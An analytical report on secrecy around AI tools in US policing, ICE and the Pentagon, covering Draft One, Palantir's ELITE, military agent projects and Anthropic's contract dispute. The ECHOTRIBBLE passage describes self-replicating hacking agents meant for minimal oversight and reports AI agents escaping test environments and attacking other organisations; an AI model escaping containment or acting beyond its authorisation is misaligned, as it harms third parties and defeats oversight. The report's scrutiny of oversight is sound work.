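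Overwatch had led to no known arrests by the summer of 2024. After six months, Pinal County's sheriff's office said it had made no arrests but was following a lead in an arson case. Six months is short for a trafficking investigation, so this is weak evidence that the product fails. But reporters do not appear to have linked any arrest to Overwatch since then either, and an arrest would be the easiest success for the company to publicise. The product's legal basis was still under discussion in August 2026, when WBUR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) featured Koebler discussing a company that offers AI personas to police across the country.

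Police have since made an arrest with a similar method, though the case has no known link to Massive Blue. In October 2026, *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child to Lure Out a Suspected Predator* (Cole, 2026) reported the arrest of a high school maintenance worker who had tried to meet an AI persona he believed was a 15-year-old boy. Police used AI-generated photographs, so they did not have to put a real child's picture online. If an officer typed the messages, the AI supplied only the photographs, and the operation differed little from an ordinary sting.

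Software that writes undercover messages itself raises harder questions in court. American police generally do not need a warrant to pose as someone else. They usually applied for some kind of order to use a cell-site simulator, which gave a suspicious judge a chance to ask questions. An undercover chat requires no application, so a judge may not hear of the persona until trial, if at all. A defendant might claim entrapment, meaning that the government induced a crime he was not already inclined to commit. His lawyer needs every message to argue this, including any in which the persona first suggested the crime.

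Criminal Legal News points out that outsiders do not know whether detectives can leave messages out of the record. It also raises the possibility that police might treat an AI persona as a confidential informant and not mention that an AI produced the lead, as a Florida department did with a cell-site simulator. A complete log would make an AI persona easier to check than a human undercover officer, whose spoken conversations may leave no record, but only if neither the police nor the company can edit the log or withhold it from the defence.

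### Draft One and the missing first draft

Axon, the largest US supplier of police body cameras, sells software called Draft One that writes a first version of an officer's report. An officer asks for each draft and decides what to file, so the software is not an agent. It still matters here because a court may be unable to tell what the software contributed to the evidence.

When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically and Axon's system transcribes it. The officer can request a draft report five minutes later, according to the company's user guide. EFF (2025) reports that Axon's Draft One uses a version of ChatGPT, works only from the audio and leaves bracketed gaps for the officer to fill in or delete. The officer edits the text, signs a statement that he has reviewed it, and copies it into the department's records system. The original draft disappears when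 he closes the window.

Suppose a suspect says "yeah" several times to show that he is listening, and the AI-drafted report turns this into an admission. The officer misses the mistake and files the report. When a defence lawyer challenges him at trial, the officer can say that the software wrote the sentence, and nobody can prove otherwise. The lawyer can play the recording to show that the report is wrong, but it can't show whether the officer invented the admission or merely failed to correct it. That difference affects how far a jury should trust the rest of his evidence.

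Axon chose not to store the original because, one of its product managers told a panel, "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A colleague compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save each version of a report he is typing. In a statement to Ars Technica for *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon also stressed that a human reviews every report and that police have traditionally kept only the final one. EFF convincingly answers that an officer's drafts all come from one witness, whereas Draft One's text comes from a company's software, which did not witness the events.

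It can be hard even to find out which reports involved Draft One. When EFF investigated, Axon's logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed a setting, but a department could not export a list covering the whole force. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not identify their Draft One reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires officers to add a disclosure to each report, so it could search for the words "Draft One", and it found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Police in Frederick, Colorado, had to ask Axon, which had been tracking the reports internally. After a records request, a Frederick administrator wrote to Axon, "We love having new toys until the public gets wind of them." Axon has since added a way to export usage figures.

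Axon's Draft One includes an optional disclosure and other safeguards against errors, but police can switch many of them off. Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025) discussed a Mother Jones investigation which found that many departments trying Draft One did not disclose their use of AI, which could leave both prosecutors and defence lawyers unaware of it.

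EFF found that departments often get Draft One as an add-on to an existing Axon contract or as a trial. San Francisco police were testing it by October 2024, but the public had no confirmation until June 2025. But in January 2026, the supervisors of Pima County, Arizona, unanimously rejected a $45 million extension of the sheriff's Axon contract that included AI services. They cited privacy, oversight and cost, and told staff to review the county's existing Axon contracts, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Pima County rejects $45M Axon contract over AI concerns*. The extension went to the board because of its size, and a free trial probably would not have.

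Police want the software mainly to save time on paperwork. Axon's chief executive has said it could free up a quarter of an officer's day, and a sergeant in Heber City, Utah, says AI report-writing saves him six to eight hours a week. But the best test so far, by the criminologist and former police officer Ian Adams, found no saving. He compared when officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, started and filed their reports, at a time when only some of them had access to Draft One. Those with access were no faster, because they spent so long removing irrelevant details and correcting mistakes, although most officers believed the software had sped them up. Cushing (2026), in *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier*, relays these results from Forbes and adds that Manchester and Anchorage, Alaska, both dropped the product in 2024.

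The trial in Manchester used software that is now more than two years old, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. Still, the two cities' decisions count against the idea that police keep every tool they get. A department can go back to typing its own reports the next day, but if it gave up plate readers, it would lose a database its detectives search daily. The software also made errors that an attentive officer would catch at once. In Heber City, an AI-written report had an officer turning into a frog, because the camera had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. A wrong name or number plate is harder to notice, and officers in Lafayette reported both while testing Form One, Axon's tool for filling in report forms.

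### Laws on AI-written reports

Two states passed laws on AI-written police reports in 2025. Utah requires a disclaimer on any report that AI wrote in whole or in part, and the officer must certify that he has checked it. California's *Penal Code section 13663*, in effect since 1 January 2026, goes further. A report must name each AI program used, state that AI wrote it "either fully or in part", and carry the signature of the officer who prepared it. Police must also keep the first draft for as long as the final report, and suppliers may not sell or share the information that police give them, according to EFF.

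The rule on drafts conflicts with Axon's design. EFF wrote that police would have to save the drafts themselves, persuade Axon to change the product, or stop using it. KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025) reported that Fresno's police, who use Draft One, were among the departments preparing for the law in October 2025. The law will help judges and defence lawyers much more than reporters. California exempts the narrative part of police reports from its public-records law, so nobody outside the courts could gather a thousand drafts and count how often officers corrected them.

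Prosecutors can restrict AI-written police reports without a statute. The prosecuting attorney in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses to accept any police narrative that AI helped to write. The office said it did not fear new technology and hoped to rely on AI-assisted reports in the near future. Police have a strong reason to comply, since a report that prosecutors will not accept is useless for bringing a case.

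Disclosure would not reveal what the software had left out. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, written for the ACLU, Stanley (2026) argues that companies selling report-writing software have a commercial interest in what the reports contain. Axon sells this software along with Tasers, drones and plate readers. Motorola Solutions, which owns Vigilant, sells plate readers, face recognition and an AI report writer. Such a company could train its software to omit its other products from reports or describe them favourably. A Vigilant training slide has already told officers that if the use of a plate reader "can be left out of the report, that is what is recommended".

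Stanley doubts that any company does this yet. He compares the idea to Volkswagen, which secretly programmed its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. But Draft One can leave a surveillance tool out of a report without anyone intending it. Because the software works only from recorded speech, a plate-reader alert that no one mentions aloud will not appear in the draft. The officer has to add it, and some departments, such as the sheriff's office in Wapello County, Iowa, tell officers not to. An auditor would have to compare reports with the tools' search logs to find these omissions.

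### Palantir's software for immigration arrests

ICE uses AI mainly to find people it might arrest. Palantir has run the agency's case-management system since 2014. Agents use it to search data from several federal agencies, including people's jobs, relatives, addresses and phone records. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay Palantir $30 million to add ImmigrationOS, according to the ACLU article *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign* (Feng and Stanley, 2026).

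According to ICE's contract documents, ImmigrationOS is meant to help select people for arrest using immigration records, criminal histories and other criteria, to track who has overstayed a visa or left the country voluntarily, and to manage the logistics of deportation. The documents describe the software as helping with these decisions but do not show that it makes them. Feng and Stanley say only that ImmigrationOS may use AI.

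ICE added the work to an existing sole-source contract, now worth more than $145 million. It argued that only Palantir could meet its needs, partly because the company had built up "deep institutional knowledge" of the agency over more than a decade. That may well be true, but each contract ICE awards Palantir for this reason adds to that knowledge and strengthens the argument for the next one.

A second Palantir tool, ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement), puts potential targets on a map. Officers can open a file on each person that shows a name, photograph, date of birth and a score for how likely the address is to be current. The data come partly from the Department of Health and Human Services and apparently from a commercial database. An ICE officer described it in an Oregon court case as "kind of like Google Maps". He said officers would go to an area with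 many people on the map rather than to a single house with perhaps a 10 per cent chance that the target lived there, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*.

ELITE ranks and searches, while officers choose where to go and whom to detain. ICE agents testified that the app shows how many people in a place have an "immigration nexus", which covers anyone who has dealt with an immigration agency, including naturalised citizens. If officers go where the count is highest, citizens who live there are more likely to be stopped, even if the software never listed them as targets.

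In its public inventory of AI uses, the Department of Homeland Security promises human oversight of ELITE and extra checks on its results. Feng and Stanley believe the entry greatly understates what the tool can do. A leaked user guide and the officer's testimony support them on its reach, since both describe a tool for choosing areas as well as checking addresses. Neither shows how carefully officers verify a result before an arrest. To judge that, outsiders would need records of arrests that began with ELITE and of how many were mistakes.

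The inventory also lists Palantir software that uses generative AI to summarise, sort and translate tips from the public. The software does not act on the tips, but an officer who reads only the summary depends on its accuracy.

ICE also has a smaller contract for something closer to an AI agent. It has paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to AI Solutions 87, which sells "AI agents" for skip tracing, the work of finding people who have moved or gone into hiding. 404 Media's *ICE Contracts Company Making Bounty Hunter AI Agents* reported that the purchase was for the branch of ICE that arrests and deports people. The company says its agents quickly find a person and map out family and associates. Such an agent may choose its own searches, and each relative it identifies could become a new lead. But its advertised work is searching, and there is no public evidence that it contacts anyone or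 decides cases.

Two lawsuits filed in 2026 seek the records behind these systems. Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, wants the Palantir contracts, training material, and ICE's communications with the company and with the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. In April, American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group, sued ICE, Homeland Security, the tax and social security agencies and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention over their use of personal data in Palantir systems. Its case remains open. Until ICE releases more, the leaked guide and the testimony of its officers are the best sources on how ELITE works.

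### Chatbots that nobody approved

Officers can also use AI without their department buying anything. An officer who wants to finish paperwork before the end of a shift might paste notes into a free chatbot on a personal phone to tidy up a report or summarise a case file. The chief may not know, just as many chiefs did not know their officers were using free trials of Clearview AI.

Handlogten, a retired public safety lieutenant who writes a newsletter on AI in policing, looked in November 2026 for rules on police use of unapproved AI tools. *Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?* (2026) reports that he found no published guidance for police from any state attorney general, state criminal-records office or fusion centre (a centre where agencies share intelligence). The FBI's security policy for criminal justice data, updated in June 2026, mentions artificial intelligence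 once, in a passage about detecting malicious software. Its general limits on sharing such data probably already forbid pasting a criminal record into a public chatbot, but officers would have to infer that themselves.

The Washington State Patrol bars unauthorised AI from its devices, and the Illinois State Police forbid staff to enter personal or criminal justice information into any public AI system. Each rule covers only that agency's employees. New Jersey, New York and Washington have told state employees to keep sensitive data out of public tools, but did not write that guidance for police. Handlogten ran a targeted search of published documents, so he could have missed internal guidance. Even so, most local officers probably have only whatever rule their own department has written.

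In March 2026, someone asked the sheriff's office in Sarasota County, Florida, for its employees' chatbot conversations, and the office found 10,638 matches (WUSF, 2026). The number does not show whether the office had approved the tools or how many matches concerned real cases. Such a search would not normally find conversations on an officer's personal account, because a department can search only the chats it can access.

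California's disclosure law applies to these chatbots too, because it covers any AI program that helps to write an official report, whether or not the department bought it. An officer who used one would have to name it and keep the first draft. If the officer did neither, supervisors would have little chance of noticing, because a free chatbot sends the department no record of its use, whereas Axon logs each request for a draft.

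## AI agents at the Pentagon and in federal civil agencies

The Pentagon's leaders are choosing AI agents for the whole department and announcing many of them, whereas a police chief may not know which chatbots officers use. Secrecy at the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, mostly concerns contract terms and how the military uses the software. Civil agencies must publish lists of their AI uses, but they decide which uses need extra safeguards.

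### Agents for office work, targeting and hacking

In March 2026 Google began introducing agents built on its Gemini models to the Pentagon's workforce of three million, to automate routine jobs. The agents would start on unclassified networks, where most users are, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said classified and top-secret networks would follow.

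An agent that fills in travel forms poses little risk to anyone outside the agency. The same product could later handle intelligence about people on a classified network, and by then staff will be used to it.

In June 2026 the Pentagon described a more consequential tool, Agent Network, for the headquarters that run military operations in the Pacific, Latin America, Europe and elsewhere. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, including possible targets, within seconds. The Department of War said the tool does not select or strike targets by itself. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported persistent concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

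The department's assurance leaves many decisions to the software. Suppose agents scan 10,000 reports and show a commander three possible targets. The commander chooses one, but only from the three the software selected. An investigator who later asks why the military struck that target would need to know what the agents left out and why.

Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's defensive and offensive computer network operations, wants agents that act with less supervision. It is developing software called ECHOTRIBBLE that would move through an enemy's systems and "neutralize" targets there. For *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) obtained a document that answers questions from potential contractors. The document describes the project as mainly offensive and gives disabling or deleting a threat as examples of neutralizing it.

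Much of the plan was already on a public website. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes slides from a June event in Augusta, Georgia, attended by 43 people from 29 organisations. In one example, the software starts on a laptop, searches the network for other machines and produces versions of itself that can run on an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows computer. The event's web page calls for "minimal human oversight" and for software that works on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. Operators could not reach the software on such a system, so it might have to act alone.

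Companies submitted 65 papers, and on 8 October the organisers picked one bid without naming the bidder. According to the slides, a prototype was due around 23 November, about six months after work began. The organisers had still not written the contract in October, so the Army has probably missed that date.

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told The Intercept that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats was "incredibly dangerous". He founded a group that wants a moratorium on AI development, but AI companies' own disclosures support his concern. DefenseScoop reports that several leading AI companies have admitted that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. One OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. Software that copies itself from device to device adds to the risk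 because it can spread to unintended ones.

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, says the command's agents do not yet work unsupervised. He told an Army conference in October that a governance board inside the command decides which routine tasks an agent may do without a person (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). In DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents*, he says that humans are responsible for all risk and that the command has not let any agent take risks on its own.

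Eubank's account does not contradict the plan for ECHOTRIBBLE, because he was describing current work. But the board belongs to the command that wants the agents, and human supervision may weaken before anyone formally removes it. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, a human team that checks in with an agent once a day would have to review about three months of one person's work each time. The team could probably read only a summary, which the agent might have written.

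### The 2025 agreements and Anthropic's refusal

Many of the Pentagon's current AI tools grew out of agreements it made in July 2025 with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the companies would develop AI for important national security missions, but the announcements gave few details. More than a year later, after suing under the Freedom of Information Act, The Intercept reported on over 400 pages of contract documents in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

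Under the agreements, the companies were to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decisions. They would also advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, train staff, take part in simulated crises and forecast the risks of their own products. The Pentagon could brief them on military missions, threats and its plans for AI. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the risk forecasts a conflict of interest. Khlaaf is a former safety engineer at OpenAI, and the institute is a research group critical of the industry. The companies know their models best, so the Pentagon has good reason to ask for their forecasts, but it also needs independent tests.

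The Pentagon often buys AI through Other Transaction agreements, which are exempt from most federal purchasing rules. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that the Pentagon was prioritizing these agreements, and that one expert thought them ideal for sweetheart deals. It also found that nine notable AI firms had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for defence work in the last fiscal year. But the agreements save time, which matters when a model can be out of date within months.

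In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. The policy barred suppliers from imposing limits on use beyond those in statute, according to Inside Government Contracts (2026), a legal blog. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but its contract still prohibited using Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

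Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

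The 180 days ended on 2 September. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), officials still expected on 11 September to need until October to move all classified AI work to other suppliers. In March, the military's Central Command had used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. The Pentagon had therefore come to depend on Claude within months, and replacing it took longer than the department had allowed. It could still replace Claude in well under a year because rival companies sold similar models.

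### Anthropic's lawsuits

The Pentagon had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and the company sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California found that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the other case, which concerned a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude and bar its use in defence contracts (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a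 supply chain risk*).

The majority's reasoning could apply to other suppliers. A company that hosts a model can usually change the model's behaviour remotely, and OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon leaves OpenAI in control of the safety software around its models. If the power to change a model is a security risk, any company that keeps this power to enforce its limits could face the same designation.

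On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors that have shown no hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. As of 20 November, the court had not announced whether it would grant the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

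### OpenAI's terms and the suppliers that followed

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day after Anthropic's refusal, and published parts of it on 28 February. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company lists three uses it will not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It says its models will run only on cloud servers, so they cannot control a weapon from on board, and that it will keep its own safety software and cleared staff involved.

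The contract wording that OpenAI published is looser than the three prohibitions. It lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes" and bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or policy written by the Pentagon itself requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published passages give a version date for only one policy, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires testing but does not ban such weapons.

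On 2 March, OpenAI announced additional wording that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking people with personal data bought from companies. Agencies have used purchased data to avoid needing a warrant. The department also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service. But the ban covers only deliberate surveillance and applies "consistent with applicable laws", so the government may claim some room to interpret it.

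Google's agreement for classified work reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose". In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals for its classified networks with seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI) and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. DW noted that the deals left out Anthropic. Oracle was the eighth company, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. The Pentagon's announcement included the phrase "lawful operational use", and The Decoder presumes that the other companies accepted much the same terms as OpenAI. With eight suppliers, the Pentagon is less likely to depend on any one of them and has less reason to accept a supplier's limits, since another can take over the work.

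### Who should decide what the military may do

The government argues that elected officials, not vendors, should decide what the armed forces may do. Congress passes the laws and an elected president commands the military, so a company should not be able to forbid what the law permits. The government also argues that commanders need to know a system will not refuse a lawful order during an operation. Hegseth said in January that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

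Much of this is persuasive. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and a company can drop its limits as easily as it adopts them. OpenAI banned military uses until 2024, and Google abandoned a ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in 2025. A supplier may not know whether customers respect its limits. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

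But the argument works only if the law addresses the use in question. Tech Policy Press points out that the government considers domestic mass surveillance legal in some cases, and therefore allowed. Police in Baltimore used cell-site simulators for nine years before a Maryland appeals court first considered whether they needed a warrant. Under an "any lawful use" clause, an agency could treat the lack of a ruling as permission, and its own lawyers would usually be the first to decide whether a use was lawful.

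Elected officials also need to know what the military is doing with AI, but according to the Brennan Center, Congress and the public often cannot see whether it follows the laws of war and other limits. The center adds that the Pentagon itself may lack the data to monitor how well many systems perform, because they are proprietary. Under Hegseth, the Pentagon has also sharply cut its testing of major weapons systems and its work on assessing civilian harm.

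The government can make its argument without punishing a company that disagrees. The Pentagon was free to decline Anthropic's terms and buy from OpenAI, and it did so within a day. Anthropic's lawsuits are about whether the Pentagon could also exclude the company from its supply chain and from contractors' defence work.

### What the released contracts leave out

The Intercept got its documents with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Many pages were heavily redacted. As the project grew, the Pentagon added items to its list of purchases, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also blacked out an entire section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's amendment of 27 February. OpenAI has published some of its limits, but readers cannot see how the contract provides for checking compliance with them.

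The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but they do not include those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may have one. The Intercept was still waiting for those agreements in September. The OpenAI amendment also lets the company place its engineers in combat commands to help staff use the system. Those engineers could notice misuse, but only if they see what each unit is doing.

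One of the released documents, a version of the Pentagon's contract with OpenAI, asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would rarely decline a request from the military. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to that version. OpenAI says it rejected the wording and the Pentagon removed it before the two sides signed. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the released document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the statement and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

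OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since government offices sometimes release the wrong version of a file. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents was marked as a draft. The Pentagon could settle the matter by releasing the signed page. Either way, the Pentagon wanted a model that refused less often, because OpenAI itself says the department proposed the clause.

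### Civil agencies' inventories

Civil agencies disclose much more about their AI than the Pentagon does. Each year they send an inventory of their AI uses to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and publish a version of it. President Trump ordered the first inventories in 2020, and Congress made them a legal requirement in 2022. The Homeland Security entry on ELITE, Palantir's tool for finding people to arrest, comes from one of these inventories.

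Under an April 2025 OMB memo, agencies must label an AI use "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety, or has a legal or binding effect on them. An agency must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its effects in writing, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. If a system does not meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

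The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to list their individual uses of AI, and the memo does not apply to national security systems in any agency. Secrecy is easy to justify for a hacking tool such as ECHOTRIBBLE, but the Pentagon's exemption covers the whole department, including its use of Google's agents for routine office work. Those agents are much like the software that civil agencies have to list.

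In July 2026, only one of more than 50 procurement-related uses in the inventories carried the label. That may be correct if most of the others search regulations or draft routine documents. But agencies apply the label themselves, and the definition gives them room to avoid it.

Suppose an agency receives 200 bids for a contract. An AI agent rejects 180 as incomplete, and an official chooses a winner from the remaining 20. The agency could reasonably say that the use is not high-impact because the official made the decision. But the software's output was the only basis for rejecting the other 180 bids. If the agency does not label the use high-impact, the memo does not require it to assess the agent's effects or offer the rejected bidders an appeal, although they can still protest the contract through the ordinary procedure.

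An annual list also suits software that changes slowly. An agency could start using an agent soon after submitting its inventory, and the public might not hear of it for most of a year. A supplier's update could let a system that only summarised bids start rejecting them, and the published entry would be wrong until the agency revised it.

### The undisclosed testing framework

The administration has also kept secret its rules for examining the most advanced AI models before their release. Some of the companies that make them also supply the Pentagon. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The order says it does not create a licence. But that month the Commerce Department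 used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, so a company might hesitate to refuse a voluntary review.

The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the text on 7 August and then sued, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In September the government released 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, said revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy and the government then agreed on a narrower request.

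On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, answered that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the office did so despite the September agreement. The accompanying index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

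The government cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by another law, and internal deliberations. It has a reasonable case for hiding the tests, since a company could train its model to pass them and an attacker could learn what the government does not check. That does not justify hiding which models the framework covers or what a company agrees to when it takes part. The exemption for deliberations is the weakest of the three, because courts generally do not let an agency use it to hide a policy it has adopted. The exemption for classified information is harder to overcome, since judges usually defer to the government on national security.

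Protect Democracy had also asked who the framework's "trusted partners" are and for records that identify its legal authority. It received neither.

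## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The eight best-documented cases from before AI agents allow a rough comparison. Exposure means the point when courts, legislators or the public learned of a tool's use.

| Case | Source of the secrecy | Who paid | First use to exposure | Who exposed it | First legal response | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell-site simulators | FBI and Harris | Federal grants and police budgets | 16 years for federal use, about 7 for Baltimore | Daniel Rigmaiden, then lawyers and reporters | 2012 order protecting the details; first state warrant law in 2015 | Still in use |
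| Vigilant plate readers | Vigilant | Police subscriptions | About 5 years from the company's founding | Reporters and digital-rights groups | Utah restrictions, which Vigilant fought in court | Still on sale under Motorola Solutions |
| Flock plate readers | Police, some on federal advice | City budgets and grants | None for the cameras, up to 8 years for the searches | 404 Media, from a town's search log | Norfolk drivers' lawsuit, 2024 | In over 5,000 communities, but cities are leaving |
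| Palantir in New Orleans | City hall, which did not announce it | Palantir, as a gift | 6 years | The Verge | City ban on predictive policing, 2020 | Ended in 2018 |
| PredPol and LASER in Los Angeles | Little, apart from PredPol's algorithm | Federal grants for LASER; PredPol free by 2019 | Not hidden | Not applicable | None; inspector general's review, 2019 | Ended in 2019 and 2020 |
| Chicago's Strategic Subject List | Little | Federal grants | Not hidden | Not applicable | None; inspector general's review, 2020 | Ended in 2019 |
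| Hemisphere | AT&T and the DEA | White House drug grants | 6 years | The New York Times, from a police agency's records | None; inspector general's review, 2019 | Grants ended; AT&T sells ICE a similar service |
| Paragon spyware | ICE and Paragon | ICE | About a month | Reporters and campaign groups | White House freeze, 2024 | Contract closed; ICE has approved a tool it has not named |

Outsiders exposed every tool that officials had really hidden. No agency disclosed one first, and no court or council discovered one without help from a defendant, a reporter or a campaign group.

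The delays are approximate. The sixteen years for simulators run from 1995, the earliest known federal use, to 2011. *The Undue Influence of Surveillance Technology Companies on Policing* (Joh, 2017) reports that journalists, civil-liberties groups and defence lawyers began to uncover police use that year. The Paragon contract drew questions within about a month because ICE had published a notice of it, though a vague one.

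*Visible Policing* (Bloch-Wehba, 2021) borrows a distinction between deep and shallow secrets that helps to explain these differences. A secret is deep when officials conceal that it exists, and shallow when outsiders know that someone is withholding information and can roughly guess what it is. Simulators were a deep secret until Rigmaiden worked out that one had been used to find him. Plate readers were always a shallow secret, since anyone could see the cameras and ask who was searching the data. A shallow secret can still last. ICE's purchase of spyware became known almost at once, but two years later the public had seen only a fraction of the records.

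### Explanations for the secrecy

Crump blames federal grants, which let local police buy equipment without an informed vote and set no rules for its use. She calls the result a "governance void". Palantir's gift to New Orleans had the same effect without a federal agency, so city councils tend to lose oversight of tools funded from outside the city's budget.

The grant-funded programmes in Los Angeles and Chicago were fairly open, which suggests that grants better explain why there was no vote than why programmes were concealed. Informing elected officials does not always help. In Crump's account of Oakland, California, city staff diligently told the council about a plan to connect the city's surveillance systems in one centre. The council reviewed the plan for two minutes, and members took a few years to understand what staff had been telling them.

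Joh, a law professor, emphasizes the companies' role more. She writes that they influence police through nondisclosure agreements, market dominance and trade secret claims. Her example of market dominance is Taser, now called Axon. One of its representatives wrote to police officials in Richmond, Virginia, pointing out the exception for single-source products in the state's purchasing guide. In December 2015 the department signed a $2.4 million contract without competing bids.

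The explanation that companies imposed the secrecy fits Vigilant's ban on publicity and AT&T's terms for Hemisphere, but it fits cell-site simulators less well. Joh attributes the secrecy around simulators largely to Harris, but the FBI seems to have been the main force behind it. No company made Wapello County's deputies write "county resources" in their reports, or made New Orleans withhold a spreadsheet that its own analyst had built.

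Those two cases are easier to explain by the law on police records. Koningisor (2023), in *Police Secrecy Exceptionalism*, finds that police have secrecy protections that other public bodies lack. Legislators write exemptions for police into records laws, judges treat police files differently, and departments claim further protection themselves. Because of these protections, a department seldom needs a contract to keep information secret.

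A gap in the law can matter as much as an exemption from it. Friedman and Citron (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Surveillance*, argue that private companies help police gather bulk data on people they do not suspect, largely without regulation. Vigilant and Hemisphere fit this description, because companies had collected the records for their own purposes and police had only to ask. So does Locate X, a phone-location product that Babel Street developed with the data broker Venntel. Its contracts barred the data from ever appearing in court records, according to a review by AEI, a conservative think tank, of Byron Tau's book.

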